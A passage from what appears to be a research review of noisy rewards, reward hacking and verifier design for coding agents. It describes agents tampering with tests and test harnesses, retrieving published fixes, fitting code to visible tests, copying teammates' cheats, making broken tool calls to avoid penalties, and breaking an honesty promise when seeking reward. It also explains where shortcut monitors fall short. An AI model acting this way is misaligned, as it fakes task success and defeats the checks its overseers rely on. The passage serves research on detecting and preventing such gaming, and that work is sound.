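Reversing single attempts seems to do more harm than reversing whole groups, although Lv and colleagues had argued that it would only slow training. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, the best average share of tests passed was 90.0% with clean rewards, 89.1% with a tenth of groups reversed, and 86.4% with a tenth of attempts reversed, though the last figure comes from only two runs. A likely reason is that all eight attempts at an easy task can be right. Reversing the whole group then marks all eight as failures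 and leaves their advantages at zero, while reversing one attempt gives a right program an advantage of −2.65.

A wrong answer key is different because it gives the same wrong verdict every time the question comes up. Right answers always fail and one particular wrong answer always passes, so J is negative on that question even if it is positive over the whole dataset. Zhu and Kang took their wrong keys from the model's own mistakes, so the model could easily match them.

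They also tested the effect of human mistakes in database queries. Two researchers checked 600 training tasks from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with queries, and corrected 372 of them. Five large models trained on the original tasks scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than the same models trained on the corrected ones. This experiment is the closest to ordinary programming of the noise experiments discussed here, and its drops in score were among the largest.

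The same distinction helps explain a dispute about repairing the damage. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats the verifier as a channel that flips verdicts at fixed rates, and corrects for those rates. One way is to replace each reward r with (r − FPR)/J, which averages 1 for right attempts and 0 for wrong ones. Cai and colleagues report that two such corrections improved results in mathematics. *Noise-corrected GRPO* reports gains of up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in code from a related method. But when Zhu and Kang tested one of Cai and colleagues' corrections using the true error rates, they found no consistent benefit on their wrong answer keys or on the database queries. A correction based on average rates can't identify which questions have wrong keys. It also rescales every reward in the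 same way, so it can't change which attempts in a group rank highest. Egashira and colleagues describe it as effectively a change in the learning rate.

Some of the remaining disagreement comes from differences between the models tested. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise much worse than Qwen. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) traces such differences to pretraining. After further pretraining on mathematics, a Llama model responded to reinforcement learning much as Qwen does. Rough feedback may be enough when a model already has the skill and training mainly has to bring it out.

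### Tests on real software projects

No published experiment appears to have planted random and systematic errors in the tests of real software projects and compared the results. The closest study removed existing errors. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited the tasks in SWE-Gym, a training set that Pan and colleagues built. Two AI systems checked every test assertion against the issue text. If an assertion looked unfair, they wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue, and counted an error only if the tests rejected that alternative.

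The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on two equally difficult sets of 512 tasks, one original and one audited, with three runs per set. Models trained on the audited set scored 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. The sets shared 314 tasks, so these gains come from replacing 198 tasks in a set that already excluded many bad ones.

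Dropping the tasks that the model never solves, a common shortcut, brought no such gain. It removes many bad tasks, since 74% of the never-solved tasks had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. But a task on which all eight attempts fail has no effect on the weights. The harmful tasks are those where only some of the correct fixes happen to meet the test's unstated requirement, because the update then favours those fixes over the others for no good reason. These tasks made up about a fifth of the groups that affected training, with or without the shortcut.

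False positives, wrong patches that passed the tests, had no visible effect. About a quarter of the distinct passing patches on the audited tasks were wrong, and the researchers wrote new tests that caught a quarter of those. Training with the new tests did not detectably change the scores. Models trained without the new tests failed them about as often as models trained with them, so the weaker tests had not taught the models to exploit the gaps.

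This looks like the reverse of the arithmetic results, where false negatives were mostly harmless and false positives did the damage. This may be because the arithmetic errors had more in common. In that task, a model could avoid every false negative with one habit and trigger every false positive with one word. In SWE-Gym, each unfair test requires a different unstated detail, so no general habit would satisfy them all. The gaps in the tests also differ from project to project, which makes them hard to exploit systematically. Similarly, when Egashira and colleagues planted a hard-to-exploit error by accepting wrong answers of a certain length, it only delayed learning in most cases.

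Other explanations are less reassuring. The new tests failed to catch three-quarters of the known false positives. SWE-bench Verified also accepts some wrong patches, so it could miss a reduction in such patches. And each run had only 80 updates, which may be too few for a model to find and learn to exploit a gap in the tests that is common to many projects.

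## When agents learn to pass the test instead of doing the task

Zhang and colleagues' models showed no sign of exploiting weak tests after 80 updates, but agents in other training runs have learned to look up the published fix, alter the checks, or write code that handles only the cases in the visible tests. This is called reward hacking, in which an agent gets reward by exploiting a flaw in the verifier instead of doing the intended task. A reward hack is a false positive caused by something the agent did to get around the check, whereas a partial DeepChem fix can pass because nobody wrote the missing test lines.

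### How a rare exploit becomes common

Suppose one attempt in 1,000 uses an exploit that always passes, while ordinary attempts pass 10% of the time. A developer who reads 100 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing the exploit. A training run of 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include it, and the verifier will reward it every time.

With rejection sampling, the exploit makes up about 1% of the attempts accepted in the first round, because it passes ten times as often as ordinary attempts. If fine-tuning reproduces that mixture and the ordinary pass rate stays the same, the exploit's share rises to 9% after the second round, 50% after the third and 91% after the fourth. If ordinary attempts already pass 60% of the time, the exploit needs 14 rounds to reach half. Exploits therefore spread fastest on tasks the model can't do yet.

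If h is the share of attempts that use the exploit and s is the pass rate of the others, then in one round

change in h = h × (1 − h) × (1 − s) / share of attempts accepted

This is the earlier formula for the gain from filtering, with exploits in place of right attempts, and it is also a case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In the equation's simplest form, a trait spreads in proportion to its covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested the equation on a language model during 20 steps of GRPO on GSM8K. The researchers tracked features of the model's internal activity at one layer and trained only the later layers, so a given answer always had the same features. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct, yet the equation accurately accounted for how the features changed. So a trait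 can spread just because it tends to accompany success, even if nobody meant to reward it.

### Shortcuts that survive a hardened environment

For *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team looked for shortcuts in attempts by one of its own models, Qwen-Turbo. The team had already hardened the environments by deleting the later project history and cutting off network access for tasks that didn't need it. An automated review of the agent's commands, file edits and network use found seven suspicious behaviours:

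| Behaviour | Share of attempts (%) | Pass rate (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching the project's history | 21.11 | 56.55 |
| Altering what the tests expect | 3.69 | 47.29 |
| Altering the system that runs the tests | 8.25 | 41.47 |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00 | 51.62 |
| Writing the patch with the evaluator in mind | 8.78 | 56.39 |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32 | 72.34 |
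| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.03 | 61.69 |
| All attempts | 100 | 59.99 |

Attempts that showed the first five behaviours passed less often than average, and the team concludes that hardening reduced the advantage of those behaviours. Attempts that retrieved an existing solution, a behaviour the US standards agency NIST classes as "solution contamination", still passed 12 points more often than average. Hardening has less effect on retrieval because retrieval depends on what the agent decides to look for during the attempt.

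These figures are averages over all tasks, so they are weak evidence about whether a shortcut raises an agent's chance of passing. An agent may tamper with tests mainly when it is stuck. If ordinary work passes 20% of hard tasks and tampering passes 40%, tampering helps on those tasks even though its pass rate is well below the overall 60%. The averages could overstate the advantage of retrieval, since published fixes may be easiest to find for well-known projects that the model handles well anyway. If that advantage is real, though, it compounds with each round of rejection sampling, and under the same assumptions as before, retrieval would grow from 4% to half of attempts in about 16 rounds.

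### Penalising shortcuts during training

The Qwen Team then added a monitor to reinforcement learning. It compares each attempt's log with a list of patterns, such as opening a page that shows the merged fix, and lowers the reward when it finds a match. After each stretch of training, a reviewing agent inspects a sample of recent attempts, prioritizing those that passed or triggered the monitor. The team adds any recurring new shortcut to the list before training continues.

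These are the results without and with the monitor, as percentages of all attempts. "Shortcut passes" are attempts that passed the tests but triggered the monitor, and "other passes" are attempts that passed without triggering it.

| Benchmark | Shortcut passes | Other passes | All passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35 → 0.70 | 36.49 → 64.98 | 77.84 → 65.68 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76 → 0.84 | 50.73 → 66.33 | 74.49 → 67.17 |
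| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.61 → 0.13 | 33.43 → 50.27 | 54.04 → 50.40 |
| Average | 28.57 → 0.56 | 40.22 → 60.53 | 68.79 → 61.09 |

A leaderboard that counted every pass would have scored the model trained without the monitor almost 8 points higher, although over 40% of its passes came from shortcuts. Near the end of that model's training, passes without shortcuts fell sharply but the overall pass rate stayed high, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

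The 20-point rise in passes without a listed shortcut came from far more attempts avoiding those shortcuts, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the monitored model was better at fixing bugs. The share of attempts that used a listed shortcut was 38% without the monitor in training and 1% with it. Among the remaining attempts, about 65% passed without the monitor and about 61% with it. This comparison may be unfair to the monitored model, since the other model could have used shortcuts mostly on hard tasks, leaving easier tasks among its remaining attempts.

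A more basic limit is that the same monitor penalises shortcuts in training and counts them in the results. If the model learned a shortcut that isn't on the monitor's list, the monitor wouldn't penalise it, and the results would count it as an ordinary pass. Training also favours the shortcuts the monitor misses, because it penalises only the ones the monitor catches. Updating the list helps only if the reviewing agent notices the new shortcut. A second detector that wasn't used in training would give stronger evidence.

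Another approach is to plant the flaws in advance. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) adds exploits to command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, without relying on a model's or a person's judgment. The benchmark also tests whether a warning in the prompt prevents exploits that the warning doesn't mention. It can count only the planted exploits, so it complements a monitor that looks for new ones.

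### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan runs a broader test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. It measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. These are some of the results, including figures for Claude and Grok reported by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026):

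| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 |

Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so frequent cheating doesn't seem to be an unavoidable result of training a capable agent. But the test doesn't show which differences in training matter. Its definition of cheating is also broader than reward hacking in code training. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it, which did harm but didn't fool any test. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private to keep them out of training data, but this also makes its judgments harder for outsiders to check.

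How often agents cheat depends heavily on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests counted as accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did so again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. A verifier's mistake can therefore spread among agents through copying, without any training.

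The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked five frontier models for cheating in cybersecurity tests, and all five cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI defines cheating as going outside the permitted scope or breaking an explicit rule. It used a model to read the logs, and because that model misses some cases, AISI treats its counts as lower bounds. The tests were hacking exercises, so the results are weak evidence of how often the same models would cheat on an ordinary bug report.

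### Learning what the grader wants

Most of the shortcuts in the Qwen experiment depend on a particular leak or weakness. A more general strategy is to work out what the grader rewards and do that. Researchers call a model that does this a reward-seeker. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like a model trying to do the task, so developers can't use pass rates to tell the two apart.

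*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model believes about its grader to test whether the model seeks reward. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on each of two sets of invented documents, and compared how they behaved. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. The researchers used documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test and act on what it thinks the tester wants.

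They applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one coding test, the agent could finish the task only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor. An earlier snapshot broke the promise 40% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding task completion and 24% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty, a gap of 16 points. For a late snapshot, the figures were 87% and 9%, a gap of 78 points.

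The researchers tested whether the late snapshot was simply more easily influenced by documents of any kind. They used 14 coding evaluations involving harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. As training went on, the snapshots increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers. The effect changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two parties other than the grader. Training a model to cheat on tests also made it side with the grader more. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

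It is uncertain whether this happens in most training runs. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The two results can both be right, since the o3 run probably involved much more reinforcement learning, and Højmark and colleagues found only a small gap in the earlier snapshot. But the failed replication is a reason not to assume that training on verifiable rewards automatically produces reward-seeking.

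The variety of the training tasks may help explain when agents learn to pass the test instead of doing the task. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. If an agent makes 100 attempts in one environment, it has many chances to learn a trick that works only there. If it makes one attempt in each of 100 environments, it has only one chance to learn each local trick, but working out what the grader wants can help in all of them.

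In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can similarly become dominant even if it is very rare at the start, provided training is varied enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed. This complicates the reassuring result from SWE-Gym, because the differences between projects that protect against a single bad habit may also favor a model that has learned to look for weak tests in general.

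### Verifiers built to resist attack

Developers can reduce the reward for such a strategy by removing the flaws it would find. Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, built a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks, divided into 574 steps, whose verifiers treat the agent's code as potentially hostile. They use several kinds of defence:

- Separate permissions keep the agent's code away from the grading. The verifier works on a copy of the project in its own container, rebuilds the program from source, and runs it under an account that can't read the expected outputs or change the score.
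- Fresh inputs prevent the program from returning stored answers. For tasks about speed, the verifier generates inputs at grading time and uses different ones to check correctness and to measure speed. Where the official tests are public, some tasks also use altered versions of them.
- A step gets no credit if the build fails or if fewer tests run than expected, so stopping a test from running doesn't help.
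- In 56 of the tasks, the agent has no access to the public internet. Some verifiers also look for copies of the original project's code.

The researchers attacked early versions of their own verifiers and added a new check after each successful attack. One attack stored the outputs of an encryption function and returned them when the same inputs came up again, which made the function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times faster for the reference solution. The verifier now changes the inputs on every timed call. The researchers tested each new check against the attack that prompted it and against the reference solutions.

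This is good evidence that those attacks no longer work, but not that a trained agent couldn't find others. Even the best model completed a whole task in only 18.5% of its attempts, so there is probably no easy exploit that works everywhere. But scores could be this low even if an exploit worked on a few steps. Multi-step SWE also measures agents that have finished training. An agent that trained against these verifiers would make many more attempts and get a reward whenever it found a flaw.

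Much of the cost is human labour. Engineers with at least five years' experience reviewed every task in two rounds, and every step needed a reference solution, some of them tens of thousands of lines long. Much of this work would be necessary for any good benchmark, even without the need to prevent cheating. The computing costs include rebuilding the project and running it in another container after each step.

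Stricter checks can also reject good work. A scan for copied code could flag a legitimate resemblance, and testing each check against a reference solution mainly ensures that the check accepts that one solution. Failing hidden tests doesn't prove cheating either. In one attempt at a web-page layout engine, Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test but had misunderstood how to size one kind of element. That layout feature had 2 cases in the public tests and 22 in the hidden tests.

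A monitor like the Qwen Team's has different drawbacks. It has to process every attempt, and it may discourage useful research, since programmers often look up how others solved a similar problem. It also can't detect a fix that the model memorised before training began, because recalling one leaves no trace in the network log or the list of opened files. Blocking the internet doesn't stop the model from recalling a fix, and Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out memorisation in tasks built from public projects.

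## Judging work that tests cannot cover

A web page can load without errors and still have overlapping text, a menu that won't close or an animation that stutters. Developers can write tests for some of these faults if they think of them in advance. It is harder to test whether the next developer can follow the code, which is one reason the maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the patches that passed their tests.

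Other requirements only come up once the user sees the result, so nobody would have written tests for them in advance. In conversations that the Qwen Team collected, one user had to explain that they meant the text of a button in a popup, not the button in the list. Another wanted the old colours back after the assistant had changed them without being asked.

### Three demands on a verifier

The Qwen Team's three demands on a verifier are scalability, faithfulness to the user's intent, and robustness when a model optimises against it. In *The Verification Horizon*, robustness also covers unusual or hostile inputs. There is evidence against even the team's claim that most existing verifiers meet two of the three:

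| Verifier | The team's assessment | Evidence against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unit tests | Scalable and fairly robust, but cover little of the intent | Without a monitor in training, 41% of attempts on SWE-bench Verified passed using a known shortcut |
| Model judges | Scalable and faithful, but easy to exploit | The team's own judge of web pages agreed with people on at most 41% of individual comparisons |
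| Human experts | Faithful and robust, but don't scale | METR's maintainers approved only 68% of human fixes that their projects had already merged |

"Two out of three" is therefore a generous summary. All three demands are matters of degree, and the team sets no threshold for meeting them. How much each one matters also depends on how the judge is used. A judge that picks one of several finished patches needs less robustness than one used in training, because the agent hasn't had a chance to learn the judge's weaknesses.

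### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a model judge marks one by one. For *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, researchers at the company Scale AI had Claude Sonnet 4.5 explore each project for up to 30 turns and then write a rubric for the issue. The criteria cover four things: whether the edits are small and in the right place, whether the patch does what the issue asks, whether it avoids cheats such as weakened tests, and whether the code is likely to run properly. GPT-5 then reads the patch, without running it, and marks each criterion 1 or 0:

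score = Σ (weight × mark) / Σ weight

Weights range from 1 to 3. A patch that meets criteria weighted 3 and 1 but fails one weighted 2 scores 4/6, or 0.67.

Choosing among 16 patches this way worked better than choosing by generated tests and cost less, about $0.29 per issue instead of $0.52. The quality of the rubric mattered more than the quality of the grader. When the much weaker Qwen3-32B wrote the rubrics, the result fell from 54.2% to about 43%, not far above the 39.6% from picking at random. With the smaller GPT-5-mini as the grader, it fell only to 52.6%.

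Rubrics can catch faults that tests miss. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed while saving a figure because it passed an empty value to code that expected a renderer. One patch returned a dummy box of size zero whenever the renderer was missing, which stopped the crash without supplying the renderer. The patch passed every test but got a low rubric score.

The researchers had GPT-5 review rubric objections to patches that had passed the tests. It rated 54% of them useful and 46% redundant, too specific or otherwise mistaken. GPT-5 had also done the original grading, so its review was hardly independent. The human fixes scored only 0.82 on average, often because the rubric required the edit to be in a particular place. Like a narrow test, a rubric can therefore be written with only one solution in mind.

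*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a rubric to collect training data for a coding agent. At each step, the agent proposed several actions, and a judge picked one using four criteria: following a sensible workflow, gaining information, planning ahead and avoiding errors. The researchers kept an attempt only if its final patch also passed the tests. Fine-tuning on 500 attempts selected by tests alone raised the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified from 28.0% to 36.6%. Fine-tuning on attempts in which the judge had also chosen among five actions at each step raised it to 42.6%.

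They repeated the experiment with a stronger agent, which scored 48.0% before this training. The judge model scored only 43% when fixing the same bugs itself. The agent scored 50.6% after training with the judge's help and 46.8% after training without it. The researchers attribute the 1.2-point drop to chance, but chance could also explain much of the 2.6-point rise. The judge could also see the human fix, so it wasn't relying on the rubric alone. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) scores an agent's working process in a similar way, with a separate rubric for each issue.

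### What training does to a rubric

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Averaging repeated judgments reduces the noise in a judge's scores but not the bias. A bias that adds the same amount to every attempt's score does no harm in GRPO, because subtracting the group's mean removes it. Biases that favour some attempts over others, such as a preference for length, are harmful because training reinforces whatever triggers them.

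In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions in medicine and science, using either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured the share that a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

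The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. They accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, treated an implied point as stated, or accepted a related but different claim. A stronger judge makes fewer of these errors, but a second judge may make many of the same ones.

An accurate judge didn't solve the problem either. After a model was trained on medical questions with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred its answers to the untrained model's on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubrics. Without the rubrics, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and only 9% for avoiding errors or unwanted content, since it is easier to list what an answer should contain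 than all the ways it could go wrong.

These were model judgments about medical answers, so they are indirect evidence about code. Scale AI's coding rubrics may be less vulnerable to padding, because one of their four headings rewards small edits. But a rubric for a new feature or a web page could easily have the same imbalance.

*RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to reduce exploitation of the rubric by leaving out a random subset of criteria at each training step, so that the model never trains on exactly the same rubric twice. It also compares the training judge's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family to detect exploitation. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is probably learning to score well with the training judge without doing better work. A constant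 difference between the two may only mean that one judge is stricter.

### A judge that uses the web page

The Qwen Team's first judge for web pages was a static one that scored each page from its source code and screenshots, using a checklist averaging 26 items. On 671 tasks, it ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34–41% of 15,698 comparisons between individual pages. Ties may explain some of the disagreement. The judge model with the better rank correlation agreed with people less often on these comparisons.

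A ranking of models can be accurate even when individual verdicts are unreliable, because errors partly cancel out over hundreds of tasks. Reinforcement learning benefits less from this averaging because it compares only a handful of attempts at the same task, and each verdict directly affects the update.

Training also exposed a more specific weakness in the static judge. It had to infer from the code whether a form or menu would work, so it could give credit for features that were broken. Models trained against static judges wrote more and more styling and JavaScript, which raised their scores.

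The team's interactive judge works in three stages:

1. A planner reads the task and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling and filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records the screen and any changes to the page.
3. A judge model looks at frames from the recording, along with the source code, and scores the page against a checklist.

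Planning all the actions in advance takes less compute than having an agent choose each one after seeing the last result, and it avoids compounding errors. But the planner can't react if a click opens something unexpected. Reinforcement learning with the interactive judge led to higher test scores than with either of two static judges, and code length stayed stable. The judge still reads the source, so in principle long code could bias its scores.

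The team also used the interactive judge for rejection sampling, keeping the best of four attempts at each task. Fine-tuning an unfinished version of Qwen3.7-Plus on the pages it selected raised the model's score on an internal human evaluation from 78 to 84. This is encouraging because people did the scoring, but the team reports no comparison with fine-tuning on unfiltered pages, so some of the gain could have come from more training on web pages. The model's score on the team's automated benchmark also rose, from 1509 to 1545, but this is weaker evidence because the benchmark uses the same kind of judge as the one used to select the pages.

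### User reactions as labels

Users know more about what they wanted than any checklist can capture, but they rarely give a score. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and had a model label each user message as a positive, negative or neutral reaction to the assistant's previous response. Excluding opening requests, 3.5% of the messages were positive, 20.0% negative and 76.6% neutral. Satisfied users usually move on to their next request without comment. More than half of the complaints were about errors in carrying out the work, and another fifth were about misunderstandings.

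The simplest way to use these labels is to give rejected responses less weight in fine-tuning, but the results were sensitive to the weight chosen. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the responses averaged 41.8% across three versions of SWE-bench. Giving rejected responses a weight of 0.8 raised the average to 44.4%, but a weight of 0.5 lowered it to 35.1%, and leaving them out gave 37.2%. The team concludes that rejected responses still contain much that is worth learning, which is plausible, since a user may reject a long piece of work because of one mistake.

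The team's main method, Span-KTO, pushes the model away from rejected responses. It treats everything the assistant did in reply to one user message as a span, and measures how much training has changed the span's probability:

r(span) = Σ [log π(token) − log π_ref(token)]

The sum runs over the tokens in the span, π is the model being trained, and π_ref is a copy of the model frozen before this training. Training raises r for spans that users approved of and lowers it for spans they rejected, relative to a running average of r. The model learns to imitate the neutral spans in the usual way.

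Span-KTO scored 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On an internal benchmark of software tasks, it scored 28.1% compared with 14.8%. With two other values of the setting that controls how strongly the preferences affect training, it scored 57.6% and 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, so its advantage there ranged from about 2 to 6 points. SWE-bench scores patches with tests, so we can't tell from these scores whether the model got better at the things that tests miss.

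Users verify the work only indirectly in this method, because a model interprets their messages. The users were professional engineers, who can probably spot bad code better than many customers. But even they can react only to faults they notice, so a neutral label may mean that the user was satisfied or that they missed a fault.

Cursor has used live reactions from its customers as a reward for its Composer model. Compared with the earlier version's users, users of the new version kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. According to a summary of Cursor's post on daily.dev, the model also learned to avoid negative rewards by making broken tool calls and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. The Qwen Team considers user feedback relatively robust because users judge whether the work was useful. Cursor's experience suggests that this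 robustness is limited, because a model can influence which of its actions users judge.

### An agent that evaluates whole projects

When a model builds a complete project from a written description, even a careful user may miss some faults. The Qwen Team built an evaluating agent that turns the description into a checklist, inspects and runs the project, and gives it an overall score. The team tested the agent on 104 tasks based on existing projects whose original test suites could serve as an approximate answer key. For each task, the agent scored up to four projects by different models.

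The team revised the agent's instructions as it found new problems. The second column below shows how often the agent's top choice also had the best test score. The third shows how far the chosen project's test score was below the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rank agreement is 1 if the agent orders every pair of projects as the tests do, and −1 if it reverses every pair.

| Change to the instructions | Best project chosen (%) | Average loss in test score | Rank agreement |
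| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run tests instead of only reading code | 57.9 | 0.086 | 0.379 |
| Check that the project works as a whole | 63.9 | 0.088 | 0.420 |
| Don't repair the code, reuse its tests or excuse its failures | 62.4 | 0.081 | 0.440 |
| Read only the relevant parts | 67.4 | 0.089 | 0.473 |
| Follow long lists of further rules | 59.6 | 0.098 | 0.471 |

The team concludes that instructions help up to a point, after which too much detail overwhelms the model. Rank agreement rose steadily over the first four versions, which supports the first claim. The evidence for the second is weaker, because rank agreement barely changed in the last version. With about 100 tasks, an 8-point difference in the share of best choices could be largely chance. In a separate comparison, the fourth version scored 62.6% instead of 67.4%, apparently with the same model. The average loss hardly improved,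 so the extra correct choices were probably mostly between projects of similar quality.

The team then used an evaluating agent to filter training data. The same in-house model wrote and evaluated the projects, which makes shared blind spots especially likely. A model fine-tuned on 9,139 projects that the evaluator approved scored 23.5% on a benchmark of building whole projects, compared with 21.6% for one fine-tuned on the same number of randomly chosen projects. Using all 19,050 projects raised the score to 24.8%, though with more training steps. Filtering therefore helped when the amount of training data was fixed, but keeping every project worked slightly better if the developer could do the extra training.

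### Testing the judge and the checklist separately

In most of these experiments nobody knows the true quality of the work, so it is hard to tell whether a poor result comes from the judge or from the criteria. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Soft-SVeRL* by using instructions that a program can check exactly, such as writing three bullet points or avoiding a certain word. Their experiment therefore covers instruction-following, not code. They trained Cohere's Command R7B with rewards from model judges and used the exact check to measure the results.

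They varied the judge and the source of the checklist separately. The model followed 73.9% of instructions correctly before training, and these are the scores after 200 steps, in percent:

| Source of the checklist | GPT-OSS-20B as judge | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model before training | 75.1 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.4 | 84.0 |
| The true requirements | 85.9 | 86.6 |

Training with the exact check gave 87.2%. Training with even the smaller judge came within 1.3 points of that when the judge had the true requirements. A better checklist helped more than a larger judge, which matches Scale AI's result for rubrics on patches. But a good checklist couldn't make up for a very weak judge. Training brought no improvement when the original model judged with DeepSeek-R1's checklists.

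The researchers also tested whether a checklist works better than a single verdict on the whole answer. If a judge's errors on K criteria are independent, the variance of the average mark is at most 1/(4K), so more criteria mean less noise. The disadvantage is that an answer that breaks one of three requirements still earns 2/3 of the credit. The smaller judge had a Youden's J of 0.59 on single requirements and 0.14 on whole answers. Training for 500 steps gave 84.2% with its checklist marks and 80.8% with its single verdicts. With the larger judge, single verdicts (85.6%) did about as well as the checklist (85.0%).

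In another run, the model judged its own answers using the same weights that wrote them, so each update also changed the judge. The model could then increase its reward by judging more leniently instead of writing better answers. By step 400, its true score had fallen from 73.9% to 55.1%. The researchers prevented this collapse by also training the model on judgments with known answers and penalising it for approving responses that had failed the checklist. With these safeguards, the best run reached 77.0%, well below the results with a separate judge.

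### When a judge adds something to the tests

A model judge can assess work that has no tests, but it can also be swayed by features that don't affect how the code runs. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) lists six sources of bias, including comments that claim the code is correct or that an expert wrote it. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) reports that judges of software are also influenced by redundant code and by the order and length of answers, and that they prefer their own output. A generator can easily learn to add a comment or extra code if that increases its reward, much as the models in Egashira and colleagues' experiment learned to write "Certainly!".

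A safer approach is to accept a solution only if both the tests and a judge approve it, as Huang and colleagues did in a looser form. This can't accept a wrong solution that the tests reject, but it will reject some more right ones. Whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the judge misses the same errors as the tests. Suppose 10% of attempts are right, and the tests and the judge each accept 90% of right attempts and 20% of wrong ones. With tests alone, a third of the accepted attempts are right. If the tests and the judge make errors independently, requiring both to approve raises that share to 69%. If the judge instead accepts every wrong attempt that passes the tests, the share falls to 31%, because the judge removes only right attempts.

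The errors tests make seem to differ enough from those of rubrics and learned scorers that combining the methods helps in choosing among finished patches. Scale AI's researchers got better results by combining rubrics with generated tests than by using either alone, and Jain and colleagues found the same with tests and a learned scorer. Training puts this advantage at risk because the wrong attempts it reinforces are the ones that satisfy both methods.

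## Formal proofs as feedback

A test suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, but a formal proof can cover every input because it is a logical argument about what the code will do. A computer can check each step of that argument. If models could write such proofs for their own code, a wrong program could no longer pass just because no test triggered the bug.

### The parts of a verified program

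A verified program has four parts:

- The specification defines what the program must do. It usually consists of preconditions, which the input must meet, and postconditions, which the result must then meet.
- The code is the program that will run.
- The proof is an argument that the code meets the specification for every allowed input.
- The checker is software that accepts the proof only if every step follows.

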